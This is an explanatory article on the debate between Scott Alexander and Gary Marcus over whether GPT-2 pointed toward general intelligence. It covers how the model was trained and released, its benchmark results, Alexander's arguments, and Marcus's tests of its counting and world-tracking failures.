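# The Slate Star Codex and Gary Marcus exchange over GPT-2 and general intelligence

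## What was GPT-2, and how did the exchange unfold?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text. The American company OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. Within about a week, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence, the ability to reason and learn across many kinds of task, as people do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He began publishing GPT-2's mistakes in October 2019, and in January 2020 he argued in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article for the online magazine The Gradient, that they were evidence against the whole approach. Alexander did not answer him by name until June 2022. The exchange consists of separate publications over more than three years, and for most of that time each man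 was responding to other opponents.

Both arguments depend on how GPT-2 learned and on how it produces text.

### From prediction to writing

Training a language model takes a great deal of text and one exercise, next-word prediction. The computer feeds the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them and can take account of up to 1,024 at a time. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The soup was too salty for me", and the model has received the first four words. The probabilities here are invented:

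| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 |
| salty | 0.25 |
| cold | 0.10 |
| thick | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.10 |

The next word on the page is "salty", which the model had given a probability of 0.25. The training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If "salty" later gets a probability of 0.30 in the same place, the penalty falls to about 1.20. No one has to label "salty" as an adjective or explain what soup is, because the correct next word is already on the page. The program repeats this over the whole collection of text.

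The average penalty on text outside the training data is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty. A penalty of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a fair choice among four words, so lower is better. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

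Here each s is a token and the vertical bar means "given".

The model uses the same probabilities to write. A user supplies a prompt, the text to be continued, and the program picks the next word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If the prompt is "The soup was too", "hot" might cover the range from 0 to 0.50 and "salty" the range from 0.50 to 0.75, so a random number of 0.62 picks "salty". The program adds that word to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The model might now give a full stop 0.40, a comma 0.30, "for" 0.20 and everything else 0.10, in that order, so a draw of 0.81 picks "for". In the third round, "me" covers the range from 0 to 0.35, and a draw of 0.12 picks it. The result is "The soup was too salty for me", a continuation that had a chance of 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.35, or 1.75 per cent. A first draw of 0.18 would have picked "hot"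 instead, and every later probability would have depended on that word.

For a given prompt, GPT-2's probabilities are fixed, and chance enters only when a token is sampled. *Implications of GPT-2*, a forum post, illustrates this with the median of the list 9, 2, 1, 6, 8. If the model gives the right answer, 6, a probability of 80 per cent, sampling will still produce a wrong answer one time in five. Users can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token ("hot" in the soup example). They can also limit it with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k set to 2, "hot" gets two thirds and "salty" one third. A single output from GPT-2, good or bad, therefore reflects the sampling settings and some luck as well as the model.

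### What OpenAI built

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that came with the announcement, describes four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest matched OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, in size. The name GPT-2 at first referred only to the largest, whose parameter count is usually rounded to 1.5 billion. All four are Transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. The method was mostly old, but GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT and was trained on more than ten times the data. This makes it an early case of scaling, which means enlarging a model and training it on more text with more computation, without changing the method.

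GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on one another's posts. Radford and colleagues collected pages whose links had earned at least three points, taking the score as a sign that somebody had found them interesting, useful or funny. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it.

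The researchers then tested the models zero-shot, meaning without training them on examples of the tasks, so the prompt had to make the task clear. For a summary, they put a news article in the prompt and added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people often write above a summary. For translation, they gave pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by an English sentence and an equals sign. This still counts as zero-shot in the paper's sense because the example pairs are only in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters.

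The results, all for the largest model, were uneven. F1, BLEU and ROUGE in the table measure how much the model's words overlap with a human reference answer, on scales up to 100.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 55 | people: about 89 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly worse than swapping words one by one |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
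| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | three random sentences from the article: 21.0; its first three sentences: 31.6 |
| Factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | systems that search documents: 30 to 50% |

Among these tasks, GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension, where it equalled or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But Radford and colleagues found that many of its answers fitted a crude rule, such as responding to a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries looked like summaries but muddled details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Removing the cue "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the cue was having an effect. The translation scores were poor by normal standards, but they surprised the researchers, who had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes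 of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier work of this kind had used.

The factual questions were hard. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them under the same conditions and credited himself with 17. The probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers helped indicate which were right. On the one per cent of questions where those probabilities were highest, 63.1 per cent of its answers were correct. These questions included one on who wrote *The Origin of Species*, which it correctly answered with Charles Darwin, and one on which state lies on Montana's western border, which it wrongly answered with Montana.

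GPT-2 did much better at predicting text, the task it was trained on. It set records on seven of eight collections of text used to measure prediction, without training on any of them. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word from its wider context, it cut the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 (lower is better). It also scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where choosing what an ambiguous word refers to is supposed to take common sense. The previous record was 63.7 and people score above 92, but the test has only 273 items, so a few lucky answers can affect the score. Copying from the training text seems to explain little of these results. On average, 3.2 per cent of the eight-word sequences in the prediction tests also occurred in the training text, and Radford and colleagues described the benefit from this overlap as small but consistent.

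OpenAI's researchers judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. An optimist in 2019 could point out that scores generally rose with model size across the four versions. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a baseline that scored about one per cent by giving the most common answer to each type of question.

### Why OpenAI held the full model back

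GPT-2 became famous for its samples, not for scores like these. The best known continues a human-written prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The blog post *GPT-2* (March 2019) reprints it in full. The continuation reads like a news report for nine paragraphs and quotes an invented evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez, but it also describes the unicorns as "four-horned". The sample took ten tries, according to the label above it.

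In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI was fairly open about how it had selected GPT-2's samples. Staff had chosen them by hand, and getting a good one usually took a few attempts. About half the outputs were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. The failures OpenAI listed included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water.

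OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI's examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing messages. It instead released a much smaller version and the code for sampling from it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. In May 2019 it released the 345-million-parameter model and offered the two larger ones to selected partners. It released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to the public on 5 November 2019.

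The website Talk to Transformer, which let anyone type in a prompt for GPT-2 to continue, was online by 17 May, when a thread entitled *OpenAI GPT-2 Implementation* (2019) linked to it. When Alexander wrote in February, however, the public could run only the smallest version and had to judge the largest by OpenAI's samples and scores. Marcus ran his first tests in October, before the general release of the full model, so he probably used a smaller one. He published his article after that release.

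### The two writers and their texts

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and wrote there about science, medicine, philosophy and politics. Since January 2021 he has written a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his first post on GPT-2, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he warns readers that he is getting into technical matters he does not really understand.

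Gary Marcus earned his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker and is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He has long criticized neural networks as a route to intelligence. Uber bought his machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016, and he was running another, Robust.AI, when he wrote about GPT-2. He considers himself a nativist, someone who holds that minds need substantial built-in structure, and he rejects empiricism, the view that minds learn nearly everything from experience.

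The main texts and events run as follows.

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- The following week: Alexander publishes *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* and, a day later, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which answers a machine-learning researcher who had written to him about the first. Both were out by 21 February, the date on the podcast version of *Do Neural Nets Dream of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) and on that of its sequel.
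- October 2019: Marcus posts his first examples of GPT-2's failures on Twitter, and Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disputes their importance. On 14 October The New Yorker (2019) carries a long feature on predictive text, from which Marcus later takes one of the claims he attacks.
- December 2019: Marcus presents a small set of test questions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and debates the neural-network researcher Yoshua Bengio.
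- January 2020: The Gradient publishes Marcus's article.
- Later in 2020: Marcus and a co-author make a similar case against GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in MIT Technology Review.
- June 2022: Alexander replies to Marcus by name in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten.

Marcus mentions Slate Star Codex in only one sentence of the Gradient article. He lists it with The New Yorker and The Economist as a sign of how much attention GPT-2 was getting, misspells the name as "StatStarCodex", and calls the second post a podcast. He does not quote Alexander's reasoning or reply to it. He argues instead with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told The New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding, and with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had predicted that machines would reason by representing thoughts as lists of numbers.

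A search found no direct reply from either man to the other before 2022. The earliest contact it found was friendly, when Marcus praised Alexander's post about DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, the week before *My Bet* appeared. That post also led a reader to challenge Alexander's confidence that larger models would soon stop making silly mistakes, and Alexander and the reader agreed to a bet. Alexander returned to Marcus's January 2020 article to explain why he had accepted.

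## Why did Slate Star Codex see a step toward general intelligence?

Alexander thought that GPT-2 and the human mind do the same sort of thing, though GPT-2 does it much worse, and that a stronger program of the same sort could therefore learn to reason. He did not think GPT-2 was intelligent in the way people are. Much of his argument is about people. In February 2019, he compared GPT-2 with a sleeping brain, and a day later he defended the comparison against a machine-learning researcher who thought the program was only recombining what it had read.

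### Homework and hobbits

*Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* opens with an essay that GPT-2 produced from a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. Alexander concludes from it that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world." A program guessing the next word in a text about the war will do better if it learns which things are associated with the war, and better still if it learns how they are related. It may start by learning that such texts often use the word "Confederate". Alexander thought that in GPT-2 this had "flowered into a rudimentary understanding of how the Civil War worked".

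The essay is weak evidence for that last step. It mentions slavery, states' rights, Gettysburg and the Confederate flag, which are all relevant. But it also attributes a sentence John Adams wrote in 1798 to Thomas Jefferson in 1791, and it describes one way of understanding the war as both all about the South and not about the South at all. A program that had learned only which words tend to appear near "Civil War" could have produced something similar.

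The essay's tone is harder to explain that way. Commenters on the post noticed that it sounds like a student padding out an assignment, and one who worked in the field said that a prompt without the word "homework" would not have produced that style. So GPT-2 had fitted its writing to the situation described in the prompt. That is impressive for a program trained on a mix of web pages, though it suggests that GPT-2 had learned more about how students write homework than about the war.

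Alexander's main example is a battle scene. The prompt is a single sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, two heroes of *The Lord of the Rings*, advance on a band of orcs. He thought "the big picture" of GPT-2's continuation was beautiful. The program had placed the story in Tolkien's Middle-earth from two names and added Aragorn, Gandalf and a magic ring, none of which the prompt mentions. The events come in a sensible order, with good defeating evil in a fight and the winners then making speeches about it.

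Alexander wrote that the details of the sample, which OpenAI's staff had picked by hand, were a mess. Characters suddenly appear and vanish. Gandalf calls this the last battle in Middle-earth, and nobody takes any further notice. The story jumps to the hobbits Frodo and Sam waking up in Rivendell, and the number of rings switches between one and two. Alexander does not mention that Gimli, a dwarf, calls someone else "dwarf", or that he is in the thick of a battle he has not taken part in. The sample mostly gets right what usually happens in stories of this kind, but it gets wrong what is true in this particular story at a given moment.

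### The sleeping brain

Alexander thought the scene read like a dream. He argued that GPT-2 produces dreamlike stories because it works in the same way as a dreaming brain.

He was relying on a theory he had written about before, in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect next and builds a model of the world to improve those predictions. Someone trying to make sense of a chirping noise might arrive at the concept "bird", which helps predict whether the noise will continue and whether a winged animal is nearby. Language works similarly. Most people complete "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before they notice that a word is missing. "I have a little" leaves more possibilities open, with "sister" and "problem" among the likelier ones. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a very similar exercise.

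Alexander stressed that GPT-2, unlike a simpler program called a Markov chain, does more than look at the last few words. He described it as taking in the whole essay, forming an idea of where the discussion is going and then guessing, "just like we do". He pointed readers to GPT-2's results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Those results show that GPT-2 uses the wider context, but they can't show that it does so as a person would.

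Predictions become dreamlike when nothing corrects them. Alexander quotes a paper by Hobson, Hong and Friston, researchers on sleep and the brain, who describe the brain as running a virtual model of the world. The senses keep correcting this model during waking hours but not during dreams. GPT-2 also has nothing to correct it as it writes. Each word it samples becomes part of the text it has to continue, so once "the Two Rings" had appeared, no outside source could correct the number of rings.

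This explains why a story might drift, but not why it should drift in the way dreams do. Alexander will never meet Aragorn in the person of his high-school math teacher, so why would a prediction machine come up with that? He offers three explanations, and he is candid about how little he understands the first two:

- Hobson, Hong and Friston propose that the brain uses sleep to simplify its model, which grows more complicated during the day. Alexander could not see how this would work. A model in which the world is "a uniform gray void" is very simple, and its only fault is that it doesn't fit the evidence.
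- Some machine-learning researchers told him about networks, such as Boltzmann machines, that have to generate random material as one stage of their learning.
- Dreamlike text may simply be what a poor predictor produces. Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of the job, and so the first part to fail in a weak program or in a brain running at, say, 5 per cent of its capacity.

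The Boltzmann machine explanation doesn't help much with GPT-2, whose training has no such stage. The third explanation is the most plausible, but it also weakens the comparison most. If any weak predictor makes dreamlike mistakes, then GPT-2's mistakes are evidence that it was a weak predictor, but they are little evidence about whether it works like a brain.

Alexander wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that prediction is all the brain does. In March 2019 the blog post *GPT-2* dropped this qualification, summing up his thesis as the view that all intelligence is predictive modeling, which would make general intelligence "a linear extrapolation" of what GPT-2 was doing. That is a stronger claim than any in the hobbit post, though Alexander's next post comes closer to it.

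### Plagiarists and slurry

The researcher who wrote to Alexander called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and serves "a slightly unappetizing slurry of it". Alexander begins *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* by admitting he wanted to reply that the researcher's mother was one too. He resisted, but he thought the reply would have been true, and he sets out to show why.

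He starts with plagiarism, where a very careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, such as "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and an even more careful one rearranges the whole sentence. The most careful plagiarists keep only the underlying idea, which they understand so well that they can put it in any words they like, and people no longer call this plagiarism. Each step is small, and he suggests that no sharp line divides copying from understanding.

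But the last step is larger than the others. A person with a thesaurus and some grammar could manage the earlier versions without knowing what a cell is. To express the idea in any words they like, the plagiarist has to know what mitochondria do, and Alexander includes that knowledge in his description. His example shows that rewording can be mechanical or informed, but it doesn't show which kind GPT-2 was doing. One way to find out would be to ask GPT-2 for something the original sentence doesn't contain, such as what happens to a cell when its mitochondria fail.

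Alexander credits GPT-2 with at least a crude form of the informed kind. He says it read a million fantasy battles, distilled them into the concept of a fantasy battle, and built a new one from that concept. He thinks people write such scenes the same way, since everyone blends experience into a slurry and "the difference is how finely we blend it".

Scott Alexander anticipates the objection that people have original ideas. He answers that most fantasy novels are copies of Tolkien. Lesser writers blend Tolkien's work into more Tolkien, while a writer of Tolkien's stature blends history, experience and earlier literature into a new genre. Scientists, he argues, similarly find patterns in reality that no one has seen before, and Einstein was very good at it. He adds that a program has to recognize a pattern before it can copy one, so a "pattern matcher" must also be a pattern recognizer.

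Alexander had observed that a program trained on web text could write a battle scene recognizably like Tolkien's without copying him. He explained this by saying the program had distilled a concept from the text, but the scene alone can't confirm that. His claim that people write by the same process rests on the predictive theory of the brain and on a resemblance between the results. The resemblance is weak evidence, because different processes can produce similar paragraphs. The researcher's argument is also incomplete, because calling GPT-2 a statistical pattern matcher describes how it was built but doesn't show that nothing built that way could understand anything.

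Part of the trouble is that "pattern matcher" is ambiguous. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a later essay on large language models (LLMs), discusses Alexander's joke about the researcher's mother and points out that people often mean different things by such terms. In the broad sense, a pattern matcher is anything that detects regularities and uses them. That includes all people, even Einstein, so the label is no longer a criticism. In a narrower sense, it is something that rearranges familiar phrases without tracking what they refer to, which is a serious criticism and isn't obviously true of Einstein. Alexander's retort works for the broad sense, but the researcher may well have meant the narrow one.

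Alexander says he is not claiming that GPT-2 does anything more than others think it does. Instead, he writes, "I'm trying to play down humans." His position is harder to refute by pointing to GPT-2's blunders because he conceded them from the start. But much of his case depends on a low estimate of human thought, which GPT-2's output could not establish.

### Skills that nobody taught

Alexander's argument draws most on GPT-2 when he discusses what he calls its faculties. He gives the modest examples of counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry. No one set out to teach GPT-2 these things; it learned them by being trained to predict the next word. Alexander argues that what people call deep understanding, including reason, also consists of faculties. He writes, "AIs don't have them yet. But they can learn." He takes this idea to its extreme in a thought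 experiment in which a vastly larger model proves P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science.

GPT-2 was "untaught" only in the sense that nobody planned lessons for it. The web supplied many examples, in a fairly fixed form, of numbered lists, names followed by their initials in brackets, and poems. Radford and colleagues described their result as a promising path toward systems that learn tasks "from their naturally occurring demonstrations".

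A program can continue a list from "4." to "5." by following a sequence it has met countless times. To keep count of something in a story, it has to use what that particular story has already established. GPT-2 could continue numbered lists and still give its unicorns four horns. But the web also contains demonstrations of reasoning, in proofs, arguments and worked problems, and GPT-2's scores had generally risen with its size. Alexander's inference from three small skills to reasoning was a reasonable bet, but not much more, because it was unclear whether reasoning is another skill of the same kind.

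The puzzle persisted after GPT-2. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) cites an author who calls language models "a kind of universal mimic" and, a few lines later, lists abilities that appear as the models grow, such as explaining jokes and writing computer code. Alexander would answer that the two claims don't conflict, because good enough mimicry requires those abilities.

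Scott Alexander's follow-up post, *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (14 March 2019), shows how unreliable one of the three skills was. It discusses verse that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen generated with GPT-2. Branwen prompted the model with several pieces by Alexander Pope, who always rhymes in the same strict way. Each time, GPT-2 wrote a first couplet in perfect Pope style and then produced "increasingly confused gibberish". Scott Alexander concluded that it could rhyme but could not maintain "the will to rhyme". The Tolkien scene had gone wrong in much the same way.

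### Does a language model know what water is?

One objection is that GPT-2 had learned only about words and had no experience of the things they describe. Alexander answered with a parable, *Meaningful*, in which two children read an AI-written sentence about boys splashing each other with water. One child is amazed that the AI understands what water is. The other replies that it knows only that the letters of "water", when they appear near those of "splash", have a statistical relationship to the letters of "wet".

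Two chemists overhear the children, and one remarks that they don't understand water either, since they have never heard of hydrogen and oxygen. The chemist says they know only relationships between sensations, such as that a clear, shiny appearance goes with a cold, wet feeling and a refreshing taste. Two angels then find the chemists' knowledge just as shallow.

In the comments, Alexander accepted that one system of knowledge can correspond to another, as words correspond to sensations and sensations to chemistry, but he rejected the idea that any of them is "the Real Thing" while the others are only symbol shuffling.

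The parable is a good argument against the claim that sensation is the one true source of meaning, but a weaker one for the claim that GPT-2 understood much. The child in the story can connect the word to what she sees and feels, and she can get out of the way of a bucket, while GPT-2 had only the words. One commenter, Phil H, proposed that a computer knows what a word means if it can do something outside language that matches the word, such as picking out the right picture. Alexander said he had meant the story as an argument against that sort of view.

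Another commenter, daneelssoul, focused on the use of text rather than sensation. A person reading an arithmetic textbook realizes that it is about adding numbers and can follow its instructions, whereas GPT-2, in daneelssoul's view, treats the book as another sample of English. daneelssoul thought a later version might generalize from enough correct sums, but would learn nothing about how to add from an explanation with no sums in it.

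Others replied that hardly anyone learns arithmetic that way. The commenter conceded that addition was a poor example and instead cited Euclid's method of finding the largest number that divides two others, which people do learn from books. A third participant, Val, thought the real difference was that people need only one or two examples while a neural network needs thousands. The reply was that an adult who can read the book is not a blank slate, having already taken in millions of impressions.

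The cue "TL;DR:" had worked as something like an instruction to GPT-2, which complicates daneelssoul's claim a little. But the web already contained many examples of that cue. A much better test would have been to have GPT-2 follow an unfamiliar rule from its description alone, and nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

### What a careful reader finds

On 25 February 2019 the blogger Sarah Constantin published *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* on her site, Otium. She does not mention Alexander, but she uses the same OpenAI samples, including the Tolkien battle and the Civil War essay, and draws a very different conclusion from them.

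When Constantin skimmed the samples, they all looked normal. The unicorn story read like a real science press release, and the homework read like a real C student's. When she concentrated, she noticed errors and contradictions. The unicorns are named "Ovid's Unicorn" for their distinctive horn, which has nothing to do with Ovid. They may descend from a human and a unicorn, which would require unicorns to exist already. In the Tolkien scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In another sample, scientists reconstruct John F. Kennedy's brain using tissue from around his upper chest, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimeters.

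She noticed that she read in both ways herself. She was interested in a sample about Spanish history and found it obviously absurd, but a sample about video games, which bore her, seemed fine. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass "the Turing test against humans on autopilot". In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its written replies.

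Constantin's explanation draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who had noticed while grading essays that most students learn which words go together and little else. When the correct answer to an exam question differs from what those associations suggest, they usually get it wrong. Hanson calls this babbling, and he often hears it outside classrooms too. Constantin had a similar experience with job applicants, who all struck her as bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple math problem. If fluency is a poor guide to reasoning even in people, GPT-2's fluency is weak evidence that it could reason.

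Constantin and Alexander agree that a lot of human language is not very thoughtful, but they disagree about the rest. Alexander thinks more thoughtful work, even Einstein's, is the same blending done more finely. Constantin separates effortless pattern recognition, which machine learning could already do, from focused attention and explicit reasoning, which she thought were generally beyond it. She was judging the machine learning of 2019, so her view does not rule out a later model that reasons. It does imply that better prose alone would not show that a model can reason.

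Her evidence is informal, mostly her own reading, a few acquaintances and some interviews. She suggested a proper experiment, which would test whether people's ability to spot GPT-2's text correlates with brain waves associated with concentration. Still, her observation is easy to repeat with any of the samples, and it fits a comment under *Meaningful* by Bugmaster, who had once pointed a camera at a campfire and seen its face detector find a face in the flames. The photograph did look rather like a face, but only because a human brain supplied much of the resemblance. Some of the coherence in GPT-2's stories may likewise have come from their readers.

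The samples did not fool Alexander, who had listed the Tolkien scene's faults himself. But the right names, the right genre and a plausible order of events, which he counted as success, are also what a skimming reader picks up.

The same problem affects more formal signs of understanding. A commenter on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that in people, abilities such as defining an idea, summarizing it and using it properly in a sentence go closely with being able to reason about it, which is why teachers test for them. GPT-2 seemed to have these abilities without the reasoning. The example was a sentence that supports recycling because recycling does not help the environment, then gives the same reason for opposing it.

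*A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, from January 2020, describes a test that did not depend on anyone's impression of prose, a match between Alexander and a version of GPT-2 that had learned chess purely as text. Alexander had suggested the idea to Branwen, whose collaborator Shawn Presser had GPT-2 playing within a week. Presser trained it on written records of games, in which a string such as "e2e4" stands for a move. The program received no board and no rules, and it chose its moves by predicting how the record would continue. It played openings well but became unreliable when a game left familiar sequences of moves, as this one soon did. Alexander's amateurish moves accidentally resembled a standard opening called the Indian Game, and GPT-2 gave the standard replies. On its thirteenth move it put its queen on a square from which a queen often checks the white king. But Alexander's king had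 moved away and his own queen stood in its place, so he took GPT-2's queen without losing a piece in return. He blundered away a rook soon afterward but won on move 26. A commenter named Haru pointed out that GPT-2 had trained on more chess games than any person will ever see, so it was "good at learning" but had not invented a skill from scratch. The game therefore supports the idea that one design can learn very different tasks more than the idea that skills appear untaught. Branwen thought the program would improve if the training text included the position of the pieces, which GPT-2 had to work out from the list of moves every time. Alexander found it weird that something with no concept of space could learn to play at all, but when he asked how impressed anyone should be that the same AI could write poems, compose music and play chess, he answered, "I still don't know."

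## What did Marcus find when he tested GPT-2?

Marcus was much more certain than Alexander about how impressive GPT-2 was. He found that it usually gave the right kind of answer, but that the answer itself was often wrong. GPT-2 would write a number or a place where the sentence needed one, but anyone who had followed the previous sentence could see that it was the wrong number or place.

Marcus typed the opening of a sentence or a very short story into Talk to Transformer, the public website that ran GPT-2, and read the continuation. He also tried a version run by the company Hugging Face, which lists three continuations for each prompt, and got similar results. Most of his prompts have an answer that a child could check, unlike prompts for a battle scene or a homework essay, so judging the results depends less on how carefully someone reads the prose.

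The method also has weaknesses. The websites sampled their continuations, so any single wrong answer could be bad luck. In the Gradient article, Marcus doesn't say how many times he ran each prompt, how he chose the examples he printed, or which of the four sizes of GPT-2 he used. He does say that the answers to nearly every question "vary wildly, in one trial to the next". One of his prompts mentions a man from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy. Over three runs, GPT-2's answers for the man's most likely language were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". If it had assigned Greek a probability of 0.9, two or more wrong answers in three runs would occur less than 3 per cent of the time. So unless Marcus picked these three from a longer series, GPT-2 was probably far from certain, even though the prompt had just mentioned Greece.

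### What Marcus granted

Marcus begins with GPT-2's strengths, promising five but listing six, before turning to its weaknesses, which include an inability to count.

Marcus thought GPT-2's fluency was a major advance. Its sentences were almost always grammatical, and in small batches they were often indistinguishable from a native speaker's. It stayed on topic fairly well, continuing a story about animals with more about animals, although long passages wandered. It also reused names, so a passage about Chris and Terry would probably lead to more about Chris and Terry. It could answer some everyday factual questions, and often, though not always, correctly described an eclipse as the moon blocking the sun. It handled typos and missing words about as well as a search engine does. It did all this without engineers writing rules about boats, animals or eclipses.

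Marcus compares GPT-2 with the neural networks that the researcher Jeffrey Elman built in the 1990s, which handled sentences such as "woman smash plate". GPT-2 could write about practically anything, including Marcus. One sample begins with Dr. Marcus reluctantly admiring GPT-2's prose and soon moves on to an invading Chinese army and a system with 105 million divisions.

Marcus was most impressed by an example about languages. Asked to complete a sentence about which language someone who grew up in Athens speaks fluently, GPT-2 wrote "Greek". It wrote "Italian" for Rome, "Mandarin" for Shanghai, and Portuguese, Spanish and many of the local languages for Rio de Janeiro. GPT-2 has no explicit list of cities and their languages, and Marcus called its leap from city to language astonishing. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a long paper on what he thought the field should do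 instead, he added a prompt about two soldiers who walk into a bar. GPT-2 put the bar in Mosul and had the soldiers spend all their money on drinks, which captures something about people, bars, drinks and money.

Alexander could have used any of these as evidence. Both men agreed that GPT-2 had learned a good deal about the world just by predicting text. Marcus objected that this knowledge failed as soon as a prompt required GPT-2 to keep track of something.

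### Counting, and LeCun's objection

Marcus found that GPT-2 got simple counting problems wrong. Given a prompt in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, it gave the total as five and continued, "I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" For four plates with one cookie on each, it counted 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen.

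Marcus posted errors of this kind on Twitter in October 2019. By his account, Facebook's Yann LeCun dismissed the problem as a quirk of numbers and pointed out that nobody had trained the network specifically on numbers. The objection has some merit, because in ordinary web text almost any number can follow the words "the total number is", and the page often doesn't include the sum that would explain it. A program might be bad at arithmetic for that reason and still follow a story well.

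If LeCun was right, GPT-2 should have done much better on prompts without numbers. So Marcus wrote prompts with the same structure in which the answer was one of the animals or objects already mentioned. He reports that GPT-2 occasionally named the right one, but "it fails more often than not". His examples show that arithmetic was not the only problem, but he gives no count of the failures. Comparing error rates with and without numbers would have shown how much of the trouble was arithmetic.

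### Lost keys and broken bottles

In some of his prompts, Marcus asked GPT-2 where an object was. In one, which Alexander later transcribed in *My Bet*, the speaker leaves keys in a pub near an old mill town and goes home. GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". In another, the speaker has dropped off some clothes at the dry cleaner's and hasn't picked them up yet. GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house."

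Marcus suggests that GPT-2 gave that second answer because phrases like "mom's house" often appear near words about clothes, dropping off and picking up, which makes the continuation likely in general, though false in this case. He didn't search the training text to confirm this, but the explanation is plausible and also fits GPT-2's trouble with the Tolkien battle. A person reading the dry-cleaning story keeps a world model, an internal representation of what is where, and updates it as the story goes on. Marcus calls this a cognitive model and argues that GPT-2 had none. We would expect the wrong answers if he was right, but we would expect much the same answers if GPT-2 had a poor world model.

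Marcus's tests of cause and effect had mixed results. When a water bottle broke and all the water came out, GPT-2's continuation was that this left "roughly 6-8 drops of beer". In the February paper, Marcus asked what happens to the water if someone breaks a glass bottle of it. One continuation correctly had the water flow out with a splashing noise, but in another the water would probably "roll". When the bottle held toy soldiers, they would "probably follow you in there". The results for lighting a fire were also mixed. GPT-2's suggestions included a lighter or a match, but also a pint-sized furnace and a dry cotton ball "to cover the fuse".

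Marcus calls this sort of intelligence pointillistic because it works in many cases and fails in others that look very similar. He imagines a household robot faced with a stove that won't work, spending hours covering one fuse after another with cotton balls. He is clearly right that nobody could rely on such a program in practice. It is harder to decide what GPT-2's good answers show about its knowledge. A person who sometimes thought that water rolls would not understand water, but GPT-2 may have written that water rolls only because of an unlucky random sample.

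Some people told Marcus that it was unfair to expect a program to learn such things from text without pictures. He found this absurd, since readers understand text without pictures all the time, and he cited the six-word story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, about baby shoes for sale that were never worn. This reply seems to miss the objection, because readers of that story already know babies and shoes from experience. He gives a better answer in the February paper, where he notes that blind children develop rich models of the world without visual input, though they can still touch and hear things.

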